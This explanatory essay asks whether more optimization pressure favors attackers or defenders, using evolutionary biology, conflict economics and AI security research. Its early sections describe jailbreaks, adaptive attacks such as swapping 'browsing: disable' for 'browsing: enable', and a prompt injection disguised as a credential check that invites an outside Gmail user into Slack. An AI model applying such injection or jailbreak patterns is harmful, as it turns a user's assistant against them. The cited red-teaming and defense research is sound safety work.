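# Does more optimization pressure favor attackers or defenders in AI arms races?

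## What the question asks and how an advantage is measured

An arms race is a contest in which an attacker and a defender keep improving in response to each other. Several involve AI systems. For example, a company trains its chatbot to refuse some requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, and people who want the recipe try other wordings until one works. The company then trains the next version to resist the wordings that worked, and people look for new ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by attacking them and passes what it finds to the companies, which try to fix it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours.

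Suppose the company doubles its spending on this training and the attackers double theirs on the search. The attackers might gain because they find the one hole that the training missed, the company might gain because it closes holes faster than anyone can find them, or the two effects might cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked the same question about armies, missiles and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, and remarked that scholars of international security had not studied it well. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) similarly found little earlier work in machine learning on how attack and defense trade off when both get more computing power.

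### Effort, attacks and defenses

Optimization pressure is the effort a side puts into improving its attack or defense, in the form of search, selection, training or computation. In living populations, the pressure is natural selection, in which variants that do better leave more descendants without anyone having to understand why. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly calculates which small change to a set of numbers would most reduce an error and makes that change. Search methods score a pool of candidates, drop the worst and alter the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and shifts toward those that earn a reward. People also apply optimization pressure by thinking up attacks and defenses themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked language models with gradient descent, search,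 reinforcement learning and an online competition of more than 500 people. They regard human testers as still the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defense. They consider gradient methods unreliable on text, where changing one word can have a large and unpredictable effect on a model's behavior.

One well-known gradient-based attack makes 256,000 queries to the target model, 512 at each of 500 steps, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). For machines, the natural unit of optimization pressure is therefore compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, attacking or running a model. In other settings the unit may be dollars, expert hours or generations, and these units seldom convert exactly into one another.

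What the attacker is looking for depends on the system. In ordinary software it may be a zero-day, a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Against a machine-learning model it may be an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model makes a mistake, such as a photograph with pixels changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model names the wrong object. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make it act against its user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with an injection that presented a credential check as a required step before the user's request. The check began with inviting someone named Fred, at a Gmail address, to the Slack workspace. The glossary of the US National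 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term more broadly, with an entry for "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the attack. The useful distinction for working out who bears which burdens is that the user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a hidden injection.

Defenders can use adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it so that it resists them. They can also use red-teaming, which means attacking their own system, or having others attack it, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) combined the two at OpenAI. The researchers set one model to attack and others to defend, and updated both sides as they went. They rewarded the attacker for each valid break and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. They tracked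 the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. Against a given defender, the rate climbed, dipped when the defender learned to resist the attacker's current method, and climbed again once the attacker found another.

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. It can be very simple, as when early developers added the line "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Researchers often test a new defense, however, on a fixed list of prompts that beat some earlier model. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it puts almost no optimization pressure on the defense. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection, one that marks the trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted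 text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while a search tuned to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as the defense.

### Three ways of being ahead

Military theorists call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, defines it as the comparative investment each side needs for victory. In practice, people use the phrase to mean many other things. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the temptation to strike first, the money spent, the damage done, the leverage a small country gains over a large one, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that anyone could usefully define a single balance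 and thinks it is better to ask which way AI will shift the balance.

Even for someone who cares only about effort and success, "who is favored?" runs together three questions.

- Who wins at equal spending? Give both sides a million dollars and see whether the attack succeeds.
- What does the attacker pay per unit of defense? If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has invested $1 million, the price of attack is three to one. This is the offense-defense balance in its usual, narrow sense.
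- How does that price move when both sides spend more?

Older definitions tend to ignore how the advantage changes as both sides invest more. If one side must outspend the other three to one, then $6 million must beat $2 million, and the same ratio must hold for larger budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio can change, and give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little, because the invader goes around it. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome. The defender has then reached saturation, the point at which it has covered every route an attacker could use. Their models suggest that growth in both sides' investment often helps the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

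The table uses invented numbers to show how the answers can differ. "Attacker needs" is the least an attacker must spend to reach an agreed level of success.

| Contest | Defender spends | Attacker needs | Price per defender dollar | Winner at equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 | Attacker |
| A | $2 million | $300,000 | $0.15 | Attacker |
| A | $4 million | $1 million | $0.25 | Attacker |
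| B | $1 million | $3 million | $3.00 | Defender |
| B | $2 million | $5 million | $2.50 | Defender |
| B | $4 million | $8 million | $2.00 | Defender |

The attacker in contest A is far ahead on every line but losing ground, because each dollar of defense costs more to overcome than it did before. In contest B, the defender leads but is losing ground even though the attacker's cost rises from $3 million to $8 million, because the defender's own spending quadruples. Both leads would change hands if these trends went on long enough, though three points are too few to establish that they will.

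Published figures on AI safeguards mostly measure the attacker's costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. These estimates are a good guide to which model an attacker would pick, but they don't show whether the more secure developers got a good return on their money.

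Changes over time raise the same difficulty. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the AI Security Institute, whose red team Davies leads. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but the team could still jailbreak every system it tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, apparently the same comparison. Comparing the attacker's effort with the defender's requires knowing the developer's spending on safeguards too. If that spending grew less than 40-fold in the six months, which seems likely, the ratio moved in the defender's favor, at least for the kinds of request tested. Attackers' costs are also hard to estimate. Lohn notes that estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million.

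### Opponents from the past and the future

Yearly success rates can hide changes in both sides' abilities. If half of all attacks succeeded last year and half succeed this year, neither side may have improved, or both may have improved a great deal and offset each other's gains. Biologists face the same problem when they study coevolution, in which two populations repeatedly adapt to each other. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes their solution, the time-shift test, which pits one side from a single date against its opponent's past, present and future forms.

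If a defender saved in 2025 loses to attackers from 2024 20% of the time, to attackers from 2025 50% of the time and to attackers from 2026 80% of the time, the attackers have improved. This is true even if attackers won half their contests against defenders from the same year in all three years. Testing a saved attacker against earlier and later defenders shows whether the defenders have improved too. When both sides improve steadily, biologists call this arms-race dynamics. Resistance and the ability to infect both broaden over time, and the winners tend to be generalists, meaning attackers that can infect many types of host or hosts that can resist many types of attacker.

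The other common pattern is fluctuating selection, in which types rise and fall in turn without either side improving overall. A parasite population gets better at infecting hosts that were common recently and worse at infecting hosts that were common long ago. Tested only against opponents from the recent past, this looks just like an arms race. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) therefore recommends testing against opponents from several past dates. The spacing of those dates also matters. The paper cites a study of water fleas and a bacterial parasite, both revived from layers of lake sediment, in which fitness peaked when host and parasite came from the same layer. That study suggests the layers were too far apart in time to detect a faster arms race.

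Wallace and colleagues in effect ran half of a time-shift test on AI models. They saved copies of their attacker and of a defender at successive stages of training, then matched attackers with defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against every version of the defender, so the attacker had become more capable in general rather than just learning to beat its latest opponent. A time-shift test can show that a side improved between two dates, and by how much against a given opponent, but the resources used to achieve that improvement have to be measured separately.

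The test also requires old opponents that still work, which is a large part of why microbes are useful for a question about AI. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, so the phage is the attacker and the bacterium is the defender. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) lists the practical benefits of studying them: experiments are easy to control and repeat, generations are short, and researchers can archive the organisms for later study. Researchers can freeze samples of both sides during an experiment, then thaw them and test either side against past or future opponents. They can also start the same race in a dozen flasks to see whether it ends the same way each time, whereas nobody can rerun the history of software security.

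Microbial arms races are an imperfect guide to AI ones, partly because microbes do not plan. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection keeps the useful ones, so a phage population can adapt to its host only by trying variants on it. A person or an AI model, by contrast, can study a defense and design an attack for it.

The other difference is that a biological population shrinks when it is losing. Dennehy explains that when bacteria become resistant, phage numbers collapse, and the smaller population produces fewer of the mutants that might have overcome the resistance. Losing therefore reduces a population's optimization pressure when it needs more. In AI, by contrast, a group whose jailbreaks stop working can keep its staff and buy more compute, and a company whose model has just failed in public has a strong reason to increase its safety budget.

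## Evolutionary theory: why the two sides of an arms race adapt at different speeds

Evolutionary biologists give two main reasons why one side of an arms race may adapt faster. It may be under stronger selection, meaning that a small improvement makes a bigger difference to how many offspring its members leave. Or it may produce useful variants more often. A species can have either advantage without the other.

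### Running for life and running for dinner

The best-known argument about the strength of selection comes from *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979). A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, whereas a fox that loses only misses a meal. A fox that often fails may still leave some cubs before it starves, so genes for slow running should last longer among foxes than among rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle and expected it to put prey ahead of their predators.

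The attacker can also be the side with more to lose. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and a cuckoo chick that fails to fool its foster parents dies. The foster parents lose a brood but can often breed again. Many of these birds are good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but still feed the chick once it hatches. Wadhawan (2013), in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, summarizes Dawkins and Krebs's explanation: the chick's orange gape and loud begging may affect the foster parents' brains much as heroin affects an addict's. He also lists other factors from their paper. A predator that hunts several species is unlikely to be very good at catching any one of them, because it is in several arms races at once. A predator that can learn may overcome within its lifetime a defense that took its prey many generations to evolve.

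Dawkins added a complication in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the rare-enemy effect, which favors the predator. If foxes are rare, most rabbits seldom meet one, so running faster does little to increase the number of offspring they leave. Every fox, however, has to catch rabbits, so it takes part in many more chases than a rabbit does, even though each chase matters more to the rabbit.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both effects into one mathematical model. They measured the strength of selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in the chance that an attack succeeds. Call that chance p, let each fox make a attacks per unit of time, and let b stand for how sensitive foxes are to hunger. Foxes then kill each rabbit at a rate of a × p × (foxes ÷ rabbits), and hunger kills each fox at a rate of b ÷ (a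 × p). Selection is stronger on the rabbits when

b < (a × p)² × (foxes ÷ rabbits) × (foxes' death rate from other causes ÷ rabbits' death rate from other causes).

Rearranging the inequality shows that selection is stronger on the rabbits if the share of rabbit deaths caused by foxes is larger than the share of fox deaths caused by hunger. Suppose foxes cause 10% of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 30% of fox deaths. Selection is then three times as strong on the foxes, even though a rabbit that loses a chase dies. If foxes were the only cause of rabbit deaths and hunger the only cause of fox deaths, both shares would be 100% and selection would be equally strong on the two sides.

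In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speeds evolve. When rabbits greatly outnumbered foxes, the foxes ended up ahead, and in some cases caught nearly every rabbit they chased. When the numbers were closer, the rabbits ended up ahead, though never so far that almost every chase failed, because hungry foxes came under strong selection to improve. A wide gap in speed also weakened selection on the losing side. If foxes are much faster than rabbits, they still catch a slightly faster rabbit, so its extra speed gives it almost no advantage.

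These models hold population sizes fixed and leave out the disadvantages of being fast. Still, they show that the life-dinner principle holds only if other things are equal. They usually aren't, because prey tend to outnumber their predators. McLean and colleagues also cite food-web research in which traits for getting food typically evolved much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten.

In contests over AI, the two effects may favor opposite sides. Someone whose jailbreak fails loses a few minutes, while a jailbreak that works could cause serious harm and large losses for the developer. But most users are not attackers, and a developer that earns most of its money from helpful answers may be reluctant to make them worse to defend against a rare enemy. By analogy with the foxes and rabbits, the pressure on the developer depends on what share of its potential losses comes from attacks.

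### How often useful variants appear

However strong selection is, it can only act on variants that exist. Biologists call a population's capacity to produce them its evolutionary potential. A rough estimate for mutations is

useful mutants per generation = population size × mutation rate × number of workable mutations,

where the mutation rate is the chance that one particular change occurs in one individual in one generation.

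In an invented example, 100 million hosts (10⁸) have a mutation rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), and any of 100 different mutations would make a host resistant. The hosts produce 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 10 resistant mutants every generation. A billion parasites (10⁹) have the same mutation rate but need two specific changes at once to overcome the resistance. The chance of both in one parasite is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸, so the whole population produces about 10⁻⁹ suitable mutants per generation, or one every billion generations. The parasites adapt far more slowly despite being ten times as numerous, and even if they bred a thousand times as fast as the hosts, they would produce only about one suitable mutant every million host generations. Lenski and Levin argued that phages face a milder form of this problem because, as Dennehy explains, a bacterium can become resistant by losing the structure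 a phage attaches to, while the phage has to gain a new ability.

The parasites struggle almost entirely because they need both changes at once. If the first change were useful by itself and spread through the population, the second would appear in about one parasite per generation. Layered defenses raise the same issue. An attacker who can tell when a chatbot's first filter has failed can work on the filters one at a time, but one who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded may have to beat them all at once.

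Suppose both sides search harder, and the supply of useful variants rises tenfold on each side. A population that had ten per generation now has a hundred, which may help only a little, because one good mutant can be enough, though a few spares are worth having since new mutants often die out by chance. A population that had one every hundred generations now has one every ten, so its wait falls by 90%. An equal increase therefore tends to favor whichever side was short of variants, unless that side had so few that a tenfold increase still leaves it with almost none.

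Populations gain variation from migration and sex as well as from mutation. Migrants bring in variants that arose elsewhere. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* gives this as the reason parasites tend to adapt to local hosts when they move between populations more than the hosts do. Too much movement, however, makes the populations too similar for much local adaptation. Sex can combine two useful mutations that arose in different individuals, so a single lineage doesn't have to develop both. Generation time determines how many times these processes can repeat in a year.

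### Whether one variant can beat many opponents

A new variant is more useful if it works against many opponents. This is possible for parasites in one simple genetic model but not in another. In the gene-for-gene model, a host gene detects a particular molecule in the parasite, and a parasite that changes or loses the molecule escapes detection. It can then infect hosts with or without the gene, so it is a generalist. In the matching-alleles model (alleles are variants of a gene), a parasite can infect only the type of host it matches exactly.

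| Model | Parasite | First host type | Second host type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-for-gene | Has the molecule | No detecting gene: infects | Detecting gene: fails |
| Gene-for-gene | Lacks the molecule | No detecting gene: infects | Detecting gene: infects |
| Matching alleles | Type A | Type A: infects | Type B: fails |
| Matching alleles | Type B | Type A: fails | Type B: infects |

Gene-for-gene contests tend to produce arms-race dynamics, as hosts gain another way to detect parasites and parasites find a way around it. Matching-alleles contests tend to produce cycles of fluctuating selection instead. Parasites that fit the most common type of host multiply until that type becomes rare. Another type then takes its place, and the parasites that fit it multiply in turn. Real species can fall anywhere between the two models. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues,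 2014) describes wild flax and a rust fungus that infects it. Across large areas, resistance and infectivity vary together, as they would in an arms race, but within single populations the short-term changes look more like cycling.

Trade-offs usually stop an arms race before parasites can infect every host or hosts can resist every parasite. Suppose a generalist parasite can infect every host but leaves 10% fewer offspring from each infection than a specialist does. If 40% of hosts resist the specialist, the generalist does better. If only 5% resist it, the specialist does better. Hosts face a similar trade-off, because resistance that reduces their offspring by 5% helps only while the parasite would otherwise reduce them by more. The race stops when the next improvement would do more harm than good, and it can reverse. Brockhurst and colleagues point to possible reversals in wild parsnips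 and the webworms that eat them, and in poisonous newts and the garter snakes that hunt them. An AI developer faces a similar limit if training a model to refuse more attacks also makes it refuse more harmless requests.

Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees do. Or the race may cycle indefinitely.

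The idea of endless change with no lasting gain is called the Red Queen hypothesis. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973 and named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. He wanted to explain why a group of species seemed no less likely to go extinct after a long history than after a short one. His explanation was that each species' improvement makes life harder for its enemies, which improve in turn, so the average success of each stays about level. Other researchers have since questioned the fossil evidence for the extinction pattern, but the explanation has remained in use. It doesn't predict which side is ahead, since success rates could stay level whether foxes catch 5% or 95% of the rabbits they chase.

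### Do parasites lead because they evolve faster?

Biologists commonly expect parasites to adapt faster than their hosts, because parasites tend to have larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates. Researchers usually test this in nature by looking for local adaptation, exposing hosts to parasites from the same place and from elsewhere. If the local parasites do better, they are apparently adapting faster than the local hosts, and if they do worse, the hosts seem to be adapting faster.

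Some results fit the expectation well. *Environmental variation causes different (co) evolutionary routes to the same adaptive destination* followed parasites in 20 pond populations through a single epidemic. By the end, the parasites were better than their ancestors at infecting the types of host in their own pond and worse at infecting types they had not encountered. *Consistent Pattern of Local Adaptation during an Experimental Heat Wave* found that parasitic flatworms were adapted to their local pipefish in all three populations tested, although not every measure was statistically significant.

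The evidence across many species is much less clear. Parasites show local adaptation more often than hosts do, according to *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*. But *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* reports that most studies have found local adaptation in neither hosts nor parasites, including 30 of the 54 studies in a review by Greischar and Koskella.

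Relative generation time also seems to be a poor guide to which parasites lead. *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus* (Kalbe, Eizaguirre and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier meta-analyses, in which parasites were more likely to be locally adapted if they specialized in few hosts, moved between populations more than their hosts did, or were both common and very harmful. In mathematical models, the same factors mattered, while relative generation time made little difference.

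Kalbe and colleagues then studied a tapeworm that has no generation-time advantage over its stickleback hosts, because each generation of fish meets only one generation of worms. Of 1,200 fish, they kept some as unexposed controls and exposed the rest to worms from either a Norwegian lake, where the parasite is common, or a German lagoon, where it is much rarer. After 12 weeks they weighed each infected fish and its worm. The table gives the worm's average share of their combined weight.

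| | Norwegian fish | German fish |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian worms | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| German worms | 6.9% | 17.6% |

The Norwegian worms grew larger than the German ones in both kinds of fish, and the Norwegian fish were better at limiting the growth of both kinds of worm. Both sides seem to have adapted further in Norway, where the pressure was greater, yet the outcome between local worms and local fish was almost the same in both countries. Two populations can't establish a rule, but the result is consistent with a Red Queen race in which one pair has adapted further than the other.

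Hosts may also face problems more urgent than parasites. VanWallendael, Wijewardana and colleagues (2025), in *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen*, grew switchgrass from many parts of the United States in ten gardens and recorded how badly a rust fungus infected it. Northern rust had adapted to northern plants and southern rust to southern ones, whereas the plants had adapted to their regions' environments. The researchers suggest that this can happen when a parasite imposes less selection than other conditions do, which resembles the reasoning behind the rare-enemy effect.

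Sexual reproduction can help a slower-adapting host stay ahead of its parasites. A parasite that has adapted to a parent may be badly suited to offspring that each carry a different mixture of genes, especially if many genes affect resistance. Bérénos, Schmid-Hempel and Wegner (2012), in *Complex adaptive responses during antagonistic coevolution*, tested flour beetles that had evolved alongside a parasite that must kill them to spread. When exposed to parasites, 20% of these beetles died, compared with 38% of beetles from lines kept free of parasites. The coevolved parasites were also less deadly than their ancestors, killing about 25% of the beetles exposed to them rather than about 45%. The study found no general pattern of local adaptation, and Bérénos and colleagues think selection may have favored general abilities over specific ones.

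A search for local adaptation can miss a parasite that gets better at infecting every host, because such a parasite has no special advantage at home. The horse chestnut study found a similar general improvement in a host. Phages in the trees' leaves were adapted to bacteria from their own tree, which suggests that the phages were winning. But bacteria from later in the season were more resistant to earlier phages from any of the eight trees. A comparison between places at a single date would not have revealed this improvement.

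### What the theory can predict

Evolutionary theory predicts the effect of a change better than it predicts which side will win. Other things being equal, making predators rarer weakens selection on their prey, requiring two simultaneous changes slows an attacker far more than requiring one, and increasing the drawbacks of broad resistance ends escalation sooner. But other conditions vary a great deal and can change the outcome. In McLean and colleagues' first model, the level of hunger at which the advantage switches sides depends on six other quantities. Zu, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, got five different outcomes from one predator-prey model by varying how the two species affected each other and the drawbacks of the predator's improvements.

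Applying these models to AI would require measuring the equivalent quantities: how many different attacks people try, how often an attack works, whether attackers can build on a partial success, and how much a broader defense reduces the system's usefulness. Some of these quantities aren't fixed, because attackers and defenders who understand a system can choose which variants to try. A tenfold increase in their effort could produce ten times as many useful ideas, far more, or hardly any.

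## Economic models of what happens when both sides spend more

Evolutionary models track how fast each side changes, while economic models relate what each side spends to what the attacker gains. Economists who study conflict often use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success might be the chance of a break-in, the territory captured or the number of software flaws found.

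Garfinkel and Dafoe use such a function to measure the offense-defense balance in two ways. Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio between the two budgets and gives the attacker's expected success. Ratio-for-success fixes a target level of success and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that reaches it. This is the inverse of the price of attack, so a price of three to one becomes one third, and a higher figure means an easier attack. Offensive scaling means that either measure rises as budgets grow, and defensive scaling means that it falls.

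### Two sides searching for the same flaws

Suppose a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker gets a zero-day only by finding a flaw that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each side finds one more flaw per unit of effort until none are left.

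An attacker who spends A then finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N, which is min(N, A). The defender finds min(N, D) and misses a share (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N of the total. Because the discoveries are unrelated, the defender misses the same share of the attacker's flaws, on average, as of all flaws:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

The table works this out for a program with 10 flaws.

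| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes equal effort | Effort the attacker needs for one zero-day | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible | 0 |

(The second and fourth columns match only because the target is a single zero-day.)

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further growth on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer of them. This pattern is called offensive-then-defensive (OD) scaling. The attacker's cost for one zero-day rises with each row of the table, but between the first two rows it rises more slowly than the defender's spending, so attack becomes cheaper relative to defense.

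An attacker that always spends twice as much as the defender has at most five zero-days instead of 2.5, again when the defender finds half the flaws. It still has none once the defender finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion follows a similar curve. In their example, a border has ten points, each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point, and attackers need a two-to-one advantage to break through. With two units each, the defender puts 0.2 units at every point, while the attacker puts a full unit at each of two points and gets 1.2 units through in total. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. Because defending is easier at any one point, the defender is safe with half the troops it would need to fill the border.

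### When saturation is possible

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

- Local defense superiority: if the defender covers a route as fully as possible, the attacker gets almost nothing from that route.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every route that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one route where it has substantially more coverage than the defender, and to gain something there.
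- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, and something worthwhile if it succeeds on even one.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. Then

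expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A).

If interceptors work 90% of the time and surviving missiles always hit, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so equal growth always helps the attacker. To keep the average at one, the defender needs 200 interceptors against 100 missiles and 3,000 against 1,000.

This arithmetic would not apply if the defender could launch interceptors with no gaps between them, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think defensive drones have a better chance, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

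### What changes when the assumptions do

None of the simple model's assumptions hold in real searches for flaws. For instance, effort usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of effort turns up a random flaw, which the searcher may have already found. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the number of zero-days still peaks at about 2.5, but at around seven units of effort each instead of five. It then falls to about 1.1 at 20 units and 0.05 at 50. The defender never quite reaches saturation, but the number of zero-days still rises and then falls as both sides spend more.

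Correlated discoveries help the defender. If both sides use the same tool and it finds flaws in the same order, an attacker who spends no more than the defender gets no zero-days, even when most flaws remain undiscovered. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that discoveries by highly optimized search tools may overlap more than those by human searchers, which could offset some of the attacker's early advantage from automation.

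New flaws help the attacker, because the defender has to keep finding them. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month and the defender finds half of those present each month. The number left after each month's search settles at ten, or at about one if the defender finds 90%. A defender that stops searching soon loses its lead, and one that searches faster gains little if its programmers ship flawed code faster by the same proportion.

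The supply of flaws might also be unlimited. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how software flaws could be mathematically "dense", meaning that between any two there is always another, as with fractions. As N grows without limit in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the share of flaws that the defender misses approaches 100%, and the attacker keeps everything it finds. More effort on both sides would then always help the attacker, unless their discoveries overlapped.

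The model also assumes that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, and it has only one round. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, models the race between patching and exploitation separately from the discovery of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would usually leave the pattern intact, but they did not explore this in depth. Their expectation seems safest where fixes last. If attackers can study each fix and get around it, the defender may have to cover the same route again in every round.

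### Does finding a flaw first keep it from attackers?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether defenders gain much from looking for flaws. If a program has a great many flaws and people find them in random order, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one a defender just found, so fixing it prevents few attacks. Announcing the fix may even cause some, because it reveals the flaw to every attacker before many users have installed the patch.

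Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw. Publishing it leads to some amount of public damage. Keeping quiet leads to no damage if nobody rediscovers it. If an attacker does, there is a period of secret damage, followed by the public damage once the flaw comes to light. Publishing is therefore better only if

p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

If public damage would be $100 million and secret damage $25 million, p has to exceed 80%.

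Rescorla then looked for signs that defenders were depleting the supply of flaws. In records of 1,391 flaws, he could not rule out that people were finding them at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were practically endless. Under the interpretation most favorable to bug-hunters, half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. He warned that the data were poor. He also limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

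Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied that rediscovery is too common to ignore. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14 (7.7%) were independently found by someone else before Microsoft released a patch, which usually took months. Ozment argued that searches overlap because people use similar tools, concentrate on the same small security-critical parts of a program, and rush to look for each newly discovered type of flaw. He also found tentative evidence that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was shrinking, though his later work with more data found a slower decline.

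Other estimates are both higher and lower than Ozment's. According to CyberScoop, an early version of the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) estimated the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year, while a study by the research organization RAND found a rate below 6% for about 200 zero-days.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, rates like these would mean that the defender had found at most about a fifth of the flaws, well short of the half at which growth begins to help it. This is only a rough guide, because all these figures predate AI tools that can search an entire codebase. Ozment also counted rediscoveries over only a few months, so the defender's eventual coverage could be much higher. Rescorla's argument corresponds to the case in the model where N is far larger than D. The model omits the harm from announcing a fix, which could delay the point at which defenders start to benefit.

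### Defending many systems at once

A company has to protect its email, laptops, cloud storage and much else, and each is a separate attack surface. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models how the number of surfaces affects a contest in which both sides invest in AI. For a single surface,

chance of a breach = q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)).

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and d is the defender's investment. The defender's signal, s, is how much threat information it can process, and δ is how effective the defender's AI is. The attacker's investment raises h and lowers δ, because the attacker can target the defenses it meets. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

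His arms-race ratio compares the effect of one more unit of attack with the effect of one more unit of defense. Above one, the attacker's next unit changes the chance of a breach by more than the defender's does. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process signals, the ratio at the start of the race is

(α × n) ÷ (δ₀ × s × (1 + γ × (n − 1))),

where n is the number of surfaces, α is the initial effect of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of the defender's AI, and γ runs from 0, when information from one surface is no use on another, to 1, when it is fully useful on all of them.

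The n in the numerator comes from dividing the defender's attention among n surfaces. A team that watches ten surfaces instead of one has a tenth of the signal for each. If everything the team learns about one surface applies to all the others, it has the full signal for each, and n cancels out.

Partial sharing gives much of the benefit. Suppose α is 1 and δ₀ × s is 4, so the ratio for one surface is 0.25. With ten unconnected surfaces, the ratio is 2.5, which favors the attacker. It falls to about 1.3 when γ is 0.1 and to about 0.45 when γ is 0.5.

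The cancellation is exact only if processing capacity is fixed. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, adding surfaces doesn't worsen the ratio even without sharing. Even with a constant ratio, the chance of at least one breach can still rise as surfaces are added. If each surface independently has a 5% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one of ten is breached is about 40%.

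Bono extends the argument to organizations sharing information about attacks, but only by analogy, without deriving the result. A company that shares this information helps everyone but receives only part of the benefit, so companies probably share too little. They may also spend too much on private defenses that just send attackers to somebody else.

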